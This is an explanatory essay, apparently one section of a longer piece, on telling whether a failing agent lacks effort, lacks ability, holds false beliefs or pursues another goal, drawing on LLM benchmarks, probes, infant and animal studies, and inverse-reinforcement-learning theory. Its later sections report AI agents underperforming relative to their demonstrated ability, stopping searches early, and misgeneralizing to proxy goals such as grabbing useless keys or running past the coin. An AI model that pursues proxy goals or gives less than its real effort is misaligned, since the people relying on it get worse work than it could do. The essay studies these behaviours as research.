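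The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each task 30 times for each number of blocks, and left out runs that had not finished after a reasonable number of steps, usually about a hundred. The excluded runs came mainly from the smaller models, and leaving them out may have made those models' results look better if some of the runs failed because the model had lost track of its goal.

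### What the models did

No model clearly reached its ceiling on the information-gathering task or the combined task. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest, and the remaining gap could have been due to chance. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built suboptimal towers without doing so.

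Taking fewer measurements isn't always a sign of low effort. In a run of the information-gathering task with four blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured the two most promising blocks four times each and the others once, then built the tallest possible tower. This was a sensible use of ten measurements, because the task didn't require exact heights for blocks that wouldn't be used. The score depends on the height of the tower and not on the number of measurements, so it doesn't penalize this strategy.

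The plan-and-execute task shows how the score differs from competence. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very highly because they built about as well during it as when tested on building alone. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when tested on building alone, but did no better than the other models on the plan-and-execute task, so their scores were lower.

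The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which the researchers take as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. This evidence would be stronger if the tasks overlapped less, since the combined task includes the work of the others. The researchers also ran two tests of persistence. In one, a tower of blocks fell down when it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. The results matched the earlier order for all but the three Gemini models, out of eight models in total. The other test counted how many measurements a model took when estimating the height of a single block. The median counts matched the order well, with one exception, but the weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action, so a higher count doesn't always mean more effort.

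The researchers then tried to change how hard Gemini 2.0 Flash worked on the information-gathering task. It did better with a prompt to "really go for it" and worse with one suggesting that its answer didn't matter, especially when there were five blocks. Even with encouragement, it stayed well below the ceiling. If low effort were the only problem, the encouraging prompt might have helped more, but one sentence may be a weak incentive.

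In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry in five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Discouraging prompts made the models' answers shorter and worse, but encouraging prompts, including one that promised a $1,000 reward, did not consistently improve them. One discouraging prompt told the model that there was no point in trying hard. A model may treat this as an instruction to do less work, so the result doesn't show that it cares less about the task.

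Nahum and colleagues also asked the models to rate their motivation for each task from 0 to 100. Higher ratings correlated with better answers (between 0.33 and 0.41), and models were more likely to choose tasks they had rated higher. But the ratings don't separate effort from ability very well. When the models rated different aspects of their motivation, the answers fell into two groups, one about wanting to do the task and one about being able to do it. The two groups had a correlation of 0.66, so a model might report low motivation partly because it is bad at the task.

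### Is the gap really due to effort?

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* assumes that small tasks need less motivation than large ones, so a model's performance on a small task shows what it can do. If a model makes equally little effort on both, the score won't detect it. Suppose an agent could average 20 points with full effort, but makes less effort in both the separate tests and the main task. If the tests predict that it can average at most 16, and it does average 16, it scores 1, the same as if it had made full effort throughout. Similarly, if Ruth is as careless with practice puzzles as she is in real games, comparing the two won't reveal that she could do better.

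The researchers argue that their results support the assumption that the separate tests need less motivation than the larger tasks. If the separate tests needed just as much, the researchers would expect the models either to reach their ceilings or to fall short only because the larger task involves a longer conversation, which can make language models less reliable. To check whether conversation length explained the shortfall, they led the Gemini models through the larger tasks one step at a time within a single conversation, asking for the height of each block in turn and then for the height of the tower. The models usually did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so the length of the conversation can't be the full explanation. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception, since it did worse in long conversations on some versions of the tasks.

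This check doesn't show that the remaining gap is due to low effort, because leading a model through the steps also does some of the planning for it. The model no longer has to decide when to measure, how often to go back to a block or when to start building. Similarly, someone who can chop onions, boil rice and fry fish separately may still burn the fish when doing all three at once, even if they want the dinner to turn out well.

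The score therefore also depends on whether the model understands how the parts of a task fit together. The researchers read the records of the runs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea, such as measuring the blocks before choosing among them. In the three tasks with two towers, however, the researchers had to add a hint before all the models reliably understood that their first arrangement might not be the best. Without the hint, a model that submitted its first idea would have seemed to be making little effort, although it might not have realised that there was more to do.

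A low score may also reflect a competing goal. Developers may train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and either aim would make a model less likely to measure each block nine times. The researchers accept this and say they measure only how directed a model is towards the goal in its instructions. A model could therefore score low while being fully directed towards a mixture of accuracy and brevity, just as a seller who finds callers tiresome may be right to accept a lower price for her bicycle.

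The experiments show that these models often failed to use abilities they had demonstrated elsewhere. This rules out poor height estimation as an explanation of their failures, but not poor planning or a competing goal. Further experiments could help by rewarding accuracy in a way the models had been trained to respond to, or by giving them a written plan for the whole task and measuring how much of the gap between ability and performance remained.

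### Stopping early in later models

All eight models date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Later experiments use different tasks and don't calculate the score, but they find some of the same behaviour. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) tests agents that have to search for an item that someone has mentioned in conversation. Among the stronger models, between 70 and 92 percent of failures came before the agent had seen the right item. Once it had seen the item, it picked it 87 to 91 percent of the time. Several agents made little progress after their first few searches, either because they stopped looking, which would be low effort, or because they couldn't think of a better way to search, which would be inability. The overall figures don't separate the two.

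*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents that settled on unpromising approaches too quickly. After seeing this in trial runs, the researchers didn't let the agents start writing a paper in the first 48 hours unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough. A rule like this can make an agent explore for longer, but it can't ensure that the agent uses the time well.

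The amount a model writes is also an unreliable guide to how hard it is thinking about a choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested which action a model favoured at different points in its reasoning. At the median, the favoured action stopped changing 49 percent of the way through. Some of what the model wrote after that point may have been useful checking, but a word count would treat all of it as effort spent on deciding.

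### Explaining failure by false belief

An agent may also use all its abilities and fail because it is wrong about the world. A wasp that flies into a jar of sugar water usually can't get out. It surely doesn't want to be trapped, but if we choose whichever goal best predicts where it ends up, we may conclude that it does, because that goal predicts the outcome better than the goal of taking sugar back to its nest.

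One proposal for handling such cases is to make the agent's limits part of the explanation. The explanation then has five layers:

1. a model of the world as the observer understands it, in which wasps can't escape from the jar
2. the agent's own model, stated as a set of changes to the observer's, such as a belief that it can fly out again
3. the agent's goal, such as bringing sugar to the nest
4. what the agent knows about its present situation, which may be incomplete, as when a player can't see the other players' dice
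5. the limits of its reasoning, such as how many positions a chess program can examine before each move

Suppose an animal avoids the most nutritious berries in a wood because it can't tell them from a poisonous kind, though we can. Eating a nutritious berry is worth +2 to the animal, and eating a poisonous one is worth −100. If one berry in fifty is poisonous, a berry is worth (49 × 2 − 100)/50 = −0.04 on average, so the animal should avoid them all. If only one in a hundred is poisonous, the average is +0.98 and it should eat them. An observer who ignored the animal's eyesight would think that it didn't want good food in the first case.

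An agent can also make the opposite mistake and see a difference that doesn't matter. For example, a chess program might memorise how to win certain endgames but treat its two knights as different pieces. If it reaches one of these endgames with the knight it didn't memorise, it won't recognise the position and may lose. It was still trying to win, and we can predict its mistake if we know how it tells positions apart.

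This kind of explanation can become too easy, as it did when we invented a belief for the mouse that always goes left. The proposal is to penalise an explanation for the complexity of each layer, so that one simple false belief adds only a small penalty, far less than a separate false belief for every action. This favours explaining the wasp as sugar-loving, since a single mistake about jars explains its behaviour, and the same explanation predicts that it will ignore an empty jar. But the proposal doesn't settle how to measure complexity or how much extra accuracy should justify a more complex explanation.

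Independent evidence of the agent's beliefs would help more. We can ask a person what she believes, or watch what she looks at. With a language model, researchers can also examine the numbers its neural network computes as it runs.

### Reading a model's map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights are public. They gave it a grid drawn in text symbols, showing the walls, the goal and its own position, and asked it to choose one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open spaces to mazes.

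Most of the model's steps were optimal, meaning that they lay on a shortest path to the goal. The share fell from 97.3 percent on the smallest grids to 78.7 percent on the largest, and from 100 percent in open grids to 66.6 percent in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on a habit such as going right.

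To find out how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues recorded its network's activity just before it began to reason about a step. They trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to predict from this activity and a square's coordinates whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. They then applied the probe to every square to produce a map. The probe identified around 70 percent of squares correctly, and its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps off, even on the largest grids. It was less accurate at finding walls.

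The researchers then compared the model's steps with the best steps on this decoded map. On average, 57.9 percent of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the map. For example, the goal might be two squares to the right of the agent while the map puts it directly above. A step up takes the agent no closer to the real goal, but it makes sense if the map shows what the model believes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

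The share varied from 88.4 percent in fairly open grids to 37.4 percent in the densest mazes, where the model made the most mistakes. In these mazes, only one of the four possible steps is optimal. If the decoded map also has a single optimal step, but a different one, a step chosen at random from the three wrong ones would match it a third of the time. The result for mazes may therefore be little better than chance. The result for open grids is more impressive, but an open grid often has two optimal steps, so we would need a similar comparison to know how much more.

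### Is the decoded map what the model believes?

Averaged over the grid sizes, 82.5 percent of the model's steps were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9 percent were optimal on the real grid. If the model were acting on the map, its steps should fit the map better than the real grid. Most of the steps that were wrong on the map were right on the real grid, 86.6 percent of them on the smallest grids and 61.1 percent on the largest. The model therefore seems to have had information about the grid that the probe missed.

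Arghal and colleagues suggest that the map is too definite. The probe often marks several neighbouring squares as possible positions for the goal, and choosing only the most likely one hides this uncertainty. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the maps accounted for more of the model's steps than the real grid did. This fits their suggestion, but some improvement was to be expected anyway, because with more candidate positions, a step is more likely to be optimal for at least one of them.

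The researchers also looked for plans. A probe that read the network's activity before the model began to reason predicted its next step correctly 41.5 percent of the time, and one that read the activity afterwards did so 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The probes predicted all of the first five steps correctly in 7.3 percent of cases, against about 0.1 percent for guessing. However, the share of correct squares in the map fell from 75 to 60 percent after the model had reasoned. The researchers think the network may keep less information about the whole grid once it has worked out what to do next.

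Even an accurate probe shows only that the network contains the information, not that it uses it. To test whether it does, Arghal and colleagues took the activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was in a different position and copied it into the current run. If the model relied on the replaced activity, it should have moved as if it were in the other grid. Replacing the activity in a single layer did not change the model's step in any of 456 attempts. The step changed only when they replaced every layer at once. The model may spread its information about the grid across many layers, but the experiment doesn't confirm that it uses the particular map the probe decoded to choose its steps.

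The researchers also limited the model's reasoning to its "low" setting, because otherwise it didn't finish thinking about large, dense grids. Some of its false beliefs could therefore result from too little thought, in which case low effort and false belief would be two parts of one explanation. Ruth may likewise believe that a square is safe because she looked at it for only two seconds.

### A useless key and a hidden maze

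In another experiment, the grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, GPT-OSS-20B fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, so that the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. It made few wrong steps in these grids, but 75 percent of them were towards the key. When there were two equally short paths to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3 percent of the time. It reached the goal 71.4 percent of the time in that grid, compared with 75.5 percent in the same grid without a key.

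Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many computer games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions. The instructions may also have contributed, since they explained how keys and doors work even when there was no door. The model may have wrongly believed that it needed the key, or it may have been drawn to the key without believing this. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) similarly distinguishes agents that misunderstand their situation from agents that lose sight of a goal they had understood. We could test this by telling the model that the key is useless. If it then went straight to the goal, a false belief would be the likelier explanation.

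The researchers had planned to use grids that were partly hidden until the agent explored them, but dropped the idea because GPT-OSS-20B kept retracing its steps, walking into walls and heading for known dead ends. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, made the same mistakes, except that it didn't walk into walls. Both models focused on their current position and made little use of where they had been.

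Someone who watched only the agent's movements might conclude that it had no interest in the goal. Arghal and colleagues think the models more likely had never learned to solve this kind of problem. But the researchers found it hard to distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness, so they switched to fully visible grids.

### What behaviour reveals about beliefs

If we can't look inside an agent, we have to infer its beliefs from what it does. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how well such inferences can predict what the agent will do in a new environment. They make the generous assumptions that the agent always chooses what its own model of the world predicts will be best, that we know its goal, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its choices in the environment where we have observed it.

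Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and whose goal is for patients to recover. The results also depend on blood pressure.

| Out of every five patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure, recover | 1 | 2 |
| Normal blood pressure, don't recover | 1 | 0 |
| High blood pressure, recover | 1 | 1 |
| High blood pressure, don't recover | 2 | 2 |

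B is better overall, since three patients recover instead of two. Now suppose the system treats people who also take a second drug, which gives everyone normal blood pressure. Nothing changes for the two patients in five whose blood pressure was already normal. But nobody has seen how the other three respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is normal.

If the system believes that none of those three would recover with A and that two would recover with B, it will expect one patient in five to recover with A and four with B, so it will choose B. If it believes that all three would recover with A and none with B, it will expect four recoveries with A and two with B, so it will choose A. Both beliefs fit everything in the table, so we can't tell from the system's past behaviour which one it holds.

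We can still set limits on what the system believes. Measured as a share of all patients, B leads by 0.2 among those whose results we know. The remaining three-fifths could raise or lower this lead by up to 0.6, so the system must believe that B's lead is somewhere between −0.4 and 0.8. We could be sure that it will reject A only if B's lead among the known results were greater than the share of patients whose results are unknown. For example, if nine patients in ten already had normal blood pressure and B's lead among them were still 0.2, the remaining tenth could not reverse the result.

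Bellot and colleagues then relax their assumptions. The table gives the smallest lead each treatment could have in the system's view. A negative figure means the system might prefer the other treatment.

| What we assume about the system | Smallest lead for B | Smallest lead for A |
|---|---|---|
| Its beliefs about the original patients are correct | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Those beliefs may put the probability of any result wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
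| It pursues its own measure of health, which is good at least 90 percent of the time when a patient recovers | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Its own measure of health may have nothing to do with recovery | −1 | −1 |

They also consider a bounded agent, which can tell that one option is better only if the difference is large enough. If it overlooks differences of less than 0.15, for example, it might not choose B even when B is guaranteed to be better by 0.1. In the worst case, the system learns that something about its patients has changed but not what. We then can't rule out any choice, however much of its past behaviour we have seen.

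These results concern prediction, but they also affect how we should judge a failure. Suppose that B is much better for patients on the second drug, but the system gives them A. Only one in five recovers, when four in five could have with B. The system could still have exactly the same goal of helping patients recover, and a false belief about cases it had never encountered, even though it may look as if it has abandoned that goal.

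Observing the system in several environments narrows the range of beliefs it could have. This fits the earlier result that an agent's choices reveal its model of the world if it succeeds often enough at a wide range of long tasks. *General agents contain world models* also concludes that no agent can guarantee even modest success across all long tasks in environments too complicated to model accurately. Failure at some of these tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent lacks the goal.

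The most useful evidence about the medical system would be how it responds to new information. We could show it results from patients who had taken the second drug with each treatment. If it switched to B, its earlier choice probably came from a mistake about the drug. If it understood the results and kept prescribing A, a mistake about the drug could no longer explain its choice.

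## Inferring a goal from failed attempts

We can show the medical system new results and watch what it does next. Often, though, we only see someone fail and have to infer from the failure what they were trying to do. Psychologists who study this ability deliberately use failed actions, and *Unwilling or unable?* (2023), a study of dogs, explains why. If a person tries to open a box and succeeds, the goal and the result are the same, so an observer who responds correctly may have noticed only the result. If the box stays shut, the observer has to infer the goal from something other than the result.

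### Completing what an adult failed to do

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested 40 children aged 18 months with five toys they had never seen. One was a dumbbell that came apart if someone pulled hard on both ends, and another was a loop that fitted over a prong. Ten children watched an adult do each act three times. Another ten watched him try and fail three times. His hand slipped off the dumbbell, for example, or he dropped the loop too far to the left, then too far to the right, then too low. He didn't look disappointed or say what he was trying to do. Each child then had 20 seconds with the toy.

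| What the children saw | How often they did the intended act |
|---|---|
| The act done successfully | 76% |
| Three failed attempts | 80% |
| The adult handling the toy without trying the act | 20% |
| No demonstration | 24% |

The children who had seen only failures did as well as those who had seen the act succeed, and were about as quick. They could have copied the failures instead, since nine of the ten children who watched the adult merely handle the toys copied at least one of his arbitrary movements. The children also failed sometimes, especially at fitting a plastic square over a peg, which was hard for their small hands. When a child's hands slipped off the dumbbell, the child immediately pulled harder, which made the child's goal easy to see too.

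Meltzoff then showed the dumbbell to 60 more children. Half saw a person's hand slip off it, and half saw a mechanical device with pincers make the same movements. Of the children who watched the person, 60 percent pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10 percent of those who watched the device. Meltzoff concluded that children of this age understand people, but not things, in terms of goals. He left open whether they think of a goal as something in the adult's mind or only as what the action is for.

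But a failed attempt also reveals something about the toy. When the adult tried to drop a string of beads into a cylinder and missed, the beads touched the rim, which they never did when he only handled them. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, tested whether such clues were enough for infants to produce the intended act. Some infants saw each toy before and after the act, while a screen hid the act itself. Others saw the relevant parts close together, but no attempt to complete the act. Over the full 20-second response period, both groups did the intended acts as often as infants who had watched failed attempts. When the researchers counted only each infant's first action, the infants who had seen the act succeed did it most often. Huang and Charman (2005) later found that a video of the objects' movements worked about as well as one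 that emphasised how the objects moved in failed attempts.

These results weaken Meltzoff's conclusion, since some children may have worked out what the toys could do without working out what the adult wanted. But that possibility doesn't easily explain why the children responded so differently to the hand and the pincers, even though both moved the dumbbell in the same way. That comparison used only one toy and one unfamiliar device, so it doesn't show that children never attribute goals to machines. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants* reports studies in which infants as young as six and a half months identified the goals of a humanoid robot.

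### Unwilling and unable partners

Other experiments test whether an observer can distinguish two reasons for the same failure. A person who doesn't hand over a piece of food may be refusing, or may be trying and failing. Call, Hare and colleagues, in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'* (2004), found that untrained chimpanzees produced more behaviours and left the testing area sooner when the person was unwilling than when she was unable. In a similar experiment, published in 2005, Tanya Behne and her colleagues had an adult fail to give toys to infants. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient with an unwilling adult than with an unable one, but infants of 6 months showed no such difference.

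The chimpanzees might have learned from experience that people who fumble with food usually hand it over in the end, while people who pull it away usually don't. Call and Tomasello (2008) describe their earlier view that chimpanzees predict what others will do in this way, without understanding others' goals. If so, the chimpanzees knew less about people's minds than the experiment suggests. They still predicted from how the person failed whether it would be worthwhile to keep waiting, which is much of what we want to know when we ask whether someone is trying.

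### Plans that stop short

A computer can also infer goals from failures if it has a model of how agents fail. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) built such a model in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* by assuming that agents plan only a little way ahead.

1. It draws a random search budget, which is the number of situations it will examine before it stops planning.
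2. It examines possible situations one by one, favouring those with the lowest total of the steps needed to get there and its estimate of the remaining distance to the goal.
3. When the budget runs out, it carries out the plan it has so far, even if that plan doesn't reach the goal.
4. When the plan ends or something unexpected happens, it plans again.

Small budgets represent low effort, and bad distance estimates represent low skill. For example, an agent that ignores a maze's walls when estimating distance may waste a large budget exploring a dead end.

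To infer a goal, the observing program starts with many hypothetical agents, each with a goal and a partial plan. As the real agent moves, the program gives more weight to the hypothetical agents that would have moved the same way, and extends their plans when necessary. It doesn't have to work out the best route to every goal in advance.

In one example, an agent in a maze wants a blue gem. The maze also contains a red gem and a yellow one, and each key opens only one door. The agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, without realising that it should have collected two other keys first. It can then no longer get the gem. The program inferring the agent's goal treats all three gems as possible when the agent picks up the key, rules out the red one when the agent walks past the door to it, and identifies the blue one as the goal when the agent opens the door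 towards it. Some earlier methods assume that an agent can always still reach its goal, so they can't explain a failure like this.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the program with eight people, who watched ten runs and judged every six steps which gem the agent wanted. In six of the runs, the agent took an inefficient route or failed. The program's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human judgement. The correlation was 0.51 for a rival method, which assumed that agents know the best action but sometimes choose another at random. In one run, the agent seemed to be heading for the yellow gem and then turned back for a second key, which it needed only for the blue one. The people and the program both changed their guess to blue. The rival method still gave yellow a high probability, because under its assumptions turning back is a fairly likely random error. The sample was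 small, and the researchers call this a pilot study.

The rival method was better at identifying the right gem than at matching people's judgments. Three-quarters of the way through a larger set of runs, it ranked the right gem first 80 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the planning program. But the researchers had given the rival method an advantage by letting it prepare with the paths the agents would take. A quarter of the way through, the planning program ranked the right gem first 74 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the rival.

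The researchers also tested the program on agents that didn't plan as it assumed. The program always assumed the same distribution of budgets, with an average of 38 situations. The table shows how often it ranked the right goal first after three-quarters of a run. The gem mazes had three possible goals, and a task where agents stacked lettered blocks to spell a word had five.

| How the agents really planned | Gem mazes | Spelling with blocks |
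|---|---|---|
| Average budget of 8 | 53% | 70% |
| Average budget of 18 | 60% | 83% |
| Average budget of 38, as assumed | 73% | 87% |
| Same budget, better estimates of distance | 90% | not tested |
| Same budget, worse estimates of distance | not tested | 43% |
| Five human players | 79% | 73% |

The program was worse at identifying the goals of agents that made little effort or had little skill. But the researchers had given every artificial agent a goal, so the program guessed wrongly about these agents because their behaviour contained too little information or because it misinterpreted that behaviour. The program was also given a few possible goals to choose from, and it was not required to detect whether an agent had some other goal or none at all.

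### How many choices we need to see

An observer who does consider that an agent may be choosing at random needs to see more choices the worse the agent is. We can calculate how many for the mouse that goes left or right for cheese, because its MEG for each choice is also the average evidence each choice provides against random behaviour. If we want the evidence to favour the goal by 20 to 1, we divide the natural logarithm of 20, which is 3.00, by the evidence from each choice and round up to get the number of choices needed.

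| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Average evidence per choice | Choices needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 5 |
| 95% | 0.49 | 7 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 16 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 149 |
| 55% | 0.005 | 599 |

For a mouse that does only slightly better than chance, halving its advantage roughly quadruples the number of choices needed to infer its goal. The chess player who chose the best of three moves 34 percent of the time and each of the others 33 percent would have to face the same position nearly 60,000 times. Ruth, who chose the best move 60 percent of the time, would have to face the position about 15 times.

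These figures are averages, and luck makes a large difference in a short series. If the mouse that is right 80 percent of the time gets 13 of its 16 choices right, the odds are 29 to 1, but if it gets 12 right, they are only 7 to 1. The calculation also assumes we already know how reliable a cheese-seeking mouse would be. If we had to estimate this from the same choices, we would need more choices.

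Evidence that favors a goal by 20 to 1 may not be enough to convince us. If we initially thought there was a 1 percent chance that the mouse cared about cheese, this evidence would raise it to about 17 percent. But an attempt with many steps can provide much more evidence than a single choice between left and right. An agent that fetches a key, carries it past one door and opens another has done several things that would be unlikely if it were moving at random, even if it never gets the gem.

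More observations of the same kind won't help us choose between goals that predict the same behaviour. If all the cheese is yellow, for example, we can't tell whether a mouse is trying to get cheese or something yellow. Offering it white cheese solves that problem, but there is another problem that no amount of observation can solve.

### One policy, several agents

An observer who infers a goal from bad choices has to work out both what the agent wants and how it turns wants into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls the procedure that turns a goal into behaviour a planner, which may be good, bad or biased. The paper proves that even if the observer knows the agent's entire policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise, the policy fits any goal, given a suitable planner.

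Suppose we know every move Ruth would make in every chess position. All these descriptions fit.

| Ruth's goal | Her planner |
|---|---|
| Winning | Looks for good moves but often misses them |
| Losing | Looks for moves that further her goal, then does the reverse, with the same oversights |
| Making exactly the moves she makes | Perfect |
| Avoiding exactly the moves she makes | Always does the worst thing for her goal |
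| None | Follows a fixed rule that gives a move for each position |

Most of these descriptions seem absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest one, as scientists often do when several theories fit the same data, doesn't favour the sensible description. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. A planner and a goal together determine the policy, so a program that describes both can produce the policy with very little extra code. No description that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
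2. We can get some of the absurd descriptions from the policy with very little extra code. For example, we can define a goal that gives 1 point for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else, and add a planner that always takes the action with the most points.
3. These absurd descriptions are therefore almost as simple as any description can be.
4. A sensible description also has to specify which of Ruth's moves are mistakes, and how serious they are. It is probably more complex.

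If each extra bit of code halves the starting probability, as it does in a standard formal version of this rule, a description that needs 1,000 more bits starts out 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less probable. More data can't change this ratio, because all the descriptions predict the same moves. Even the description with no goal can predict Ruth's move in a new position, because its fixed rule can be "make the move that a player with Ruth's weaknesses would make if she wanted to win", which doesn't imply that she does want to win.

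We also can't use simplicity to determine whether she wants to win or lose. A program might score a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and look for the move with the highest score. If we swap the scores and make it look for the lowest, the program will be the same length and play the same moves.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claims about the absurd descriptions only for computer languages in which certain basic operations are short, since someone could design a language that made any chosen description the simplest. They only conjecture that sensible descriptions are more complex. Their main evidence is that people's judgements of rationality depend on many details. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine, and a sensible description would have to specify how much of each price is a mistake. People from different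 cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and an argument can change someone's mind about which choice was rational.

The result matters to anyone who wants to help Ruth. Suppose a helper can show her either a winning move or a losing one, and she will play whichever she is shown. If the outcome she wants is worth 1 to her and the opposite is worth −1, the worst possible loss from a mistake is 2. A helper who doesn't know whether she wants to win or lose can toss a coin, and the average loss is then 1 whichever she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that whatever the helper does, there is some goal for which the loss is at least half the worst possible.

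### What we have to assume

People often agree about each other's goals, so they must be relying on something besides behaviour and simplicity. They share beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions". Davidson's principle of charity is one such assumption, and so is Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' premise that the agent is a limited planner. If we assume that Ruth's choices usually help her get what she wants, we can rule out planners that always choose against her goals.

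An assumption like this can be useful without being very precise, but it can also be wrong. Suppose a mouse wants cheese but has mixed up two smells, so it moves away from the cheese 80 percent of the time. If we assume that mice make only random mistakes, then after 16 choices we should expect odds of 20 to 1 that this mouse is avoiding cheese rather than choosing at random. Watching it for longer would make us more confident in this wrong conclusion.

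In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out how wrong an assumption about the planner can be before it leads to the wrong goal. They considered an observer who assumes that agents are noisily rational and choose by the kind of formula that MEG uses for a single choice. Even if the agent follows a different formula, the observer will infer a goal with the right best actions, as long as the agent takes the best actions more often than any others in every situation. Ruth meets this condition in our chess position because she plays B most often. If a fondness for attacking made her play A most often, the observer might conclude that she didn't care about draws, since A is the best move for someone who counts only wins.

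Mistakes about an agent's patience or its surroundings can be more serious. If a mouse takes a crumb nearby and ignores a large piece of cheese further away, it may simply be impatient. An observer who assumes that the mouse values later rewards as much as immediate ones could conclude that it prefers crumbs. Skalse and Abate showed in a follow-up paper that even small errors in the assumed planner can lead to large errors in the inferred goal. Armstrong and Mindermann regard one attempt to learn the planner from data as well as promising. It starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the agent's behaviour, so it still relies on an assumed starting planner.

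Varying the environment helps us distinguish goals once we have assumed something about the planner. We can offer the mouse white cheese to test whether it likes cheese or yellow things, but the test works only if the mouse tends to go towards what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's result covers the agent's behaviour in every situation, so observing the agent in new situations can't alone replace the assumption.

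We could also look inside the agent. Their proof concerns only what an agent does, and two programs with the same policy may work very differently. If a chess program stores a score for each result and plays differently when we change the score, we have good reason to reject the description in which it has no goal. Researchers have decoded a language model's map of its surroundings from its network, which may help us explain a bad move as the result of a mistaken belief. But we still have to decide which parts of a system count as its goal and which as its planner, which is difficult when an agent runs on a mixture of habits.

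Looking inside the chess program may not tell us whether it is a good player that wants to win or a perverse one that wants to lose. But if it looks for the lowest score and gives wins −1, the difference seems to be only in how we label the numbers, and it would be strange to insist that the program wants to lose. With a person, there is more to disagree about. If Ruth is delighted when she wins, most of us will take this as evidence that she wanted to win, but this assumes that people tend to enjoy getting what they want. That assumption is very safe, though we couldn't have derived it from her moves.

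### Failing by pursuing another goal

Sometimes an agent fails at one goal because it is good at pursuing another. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from left to right, avoiding obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

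We would misjudge this agent if we looked only at how often it got the coin. Imagine a similar mouse that learned to find cheese in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner. We then put the cheese in one of the four corners at random, but the mouse still always goes to the top right. It gets the cheese a quarter of the time, and getting better at running mazes would not raise that rate. It would do as well by choosing a corner at random, so its MEG for cheese is 0. Its MEG for reaching the top right corner is ln 4, or about 1.39, the highest possible score.

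Langosco and colleagues contrast this with a failure of ability, in which the agent stops doing anything competently in the new environment. If the agent had run into obstacles and got stuck, we would have much less reason to think it was heading for the end of the level. In the original levels, the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end predicted the same behaviour, so we couldn't have told from even a perfect score which one the agent had. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels made the agent ignore it much less often.

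Another of their experiments resembles the case of the language model that picked up useless keys. An agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and it needed keys to open them. It trained in levels with more chests than keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. The agent had learned to value the keys, which used to be a means to its reward. Arghal and colleagues suggested much the same about the language model.

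Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind gave a similar example later in 2022. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside an expert that did. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it and lost points. It had learned to follow its partner, which had worked well until then.

Attributing a failure to a rival goal explains nothing if we choose that goal only to fit what the agent did. The explanation for the CoinRun agent is better because the coin's position in training gave us a reason to suspect the goal of reaching the end before we saw the agent fail. We can also test it by putting a wall halfway along the level with the coin in front of it. An agent that wants to reach the end should look for a way past the wall, while one that wants the coin should stop at the coin.

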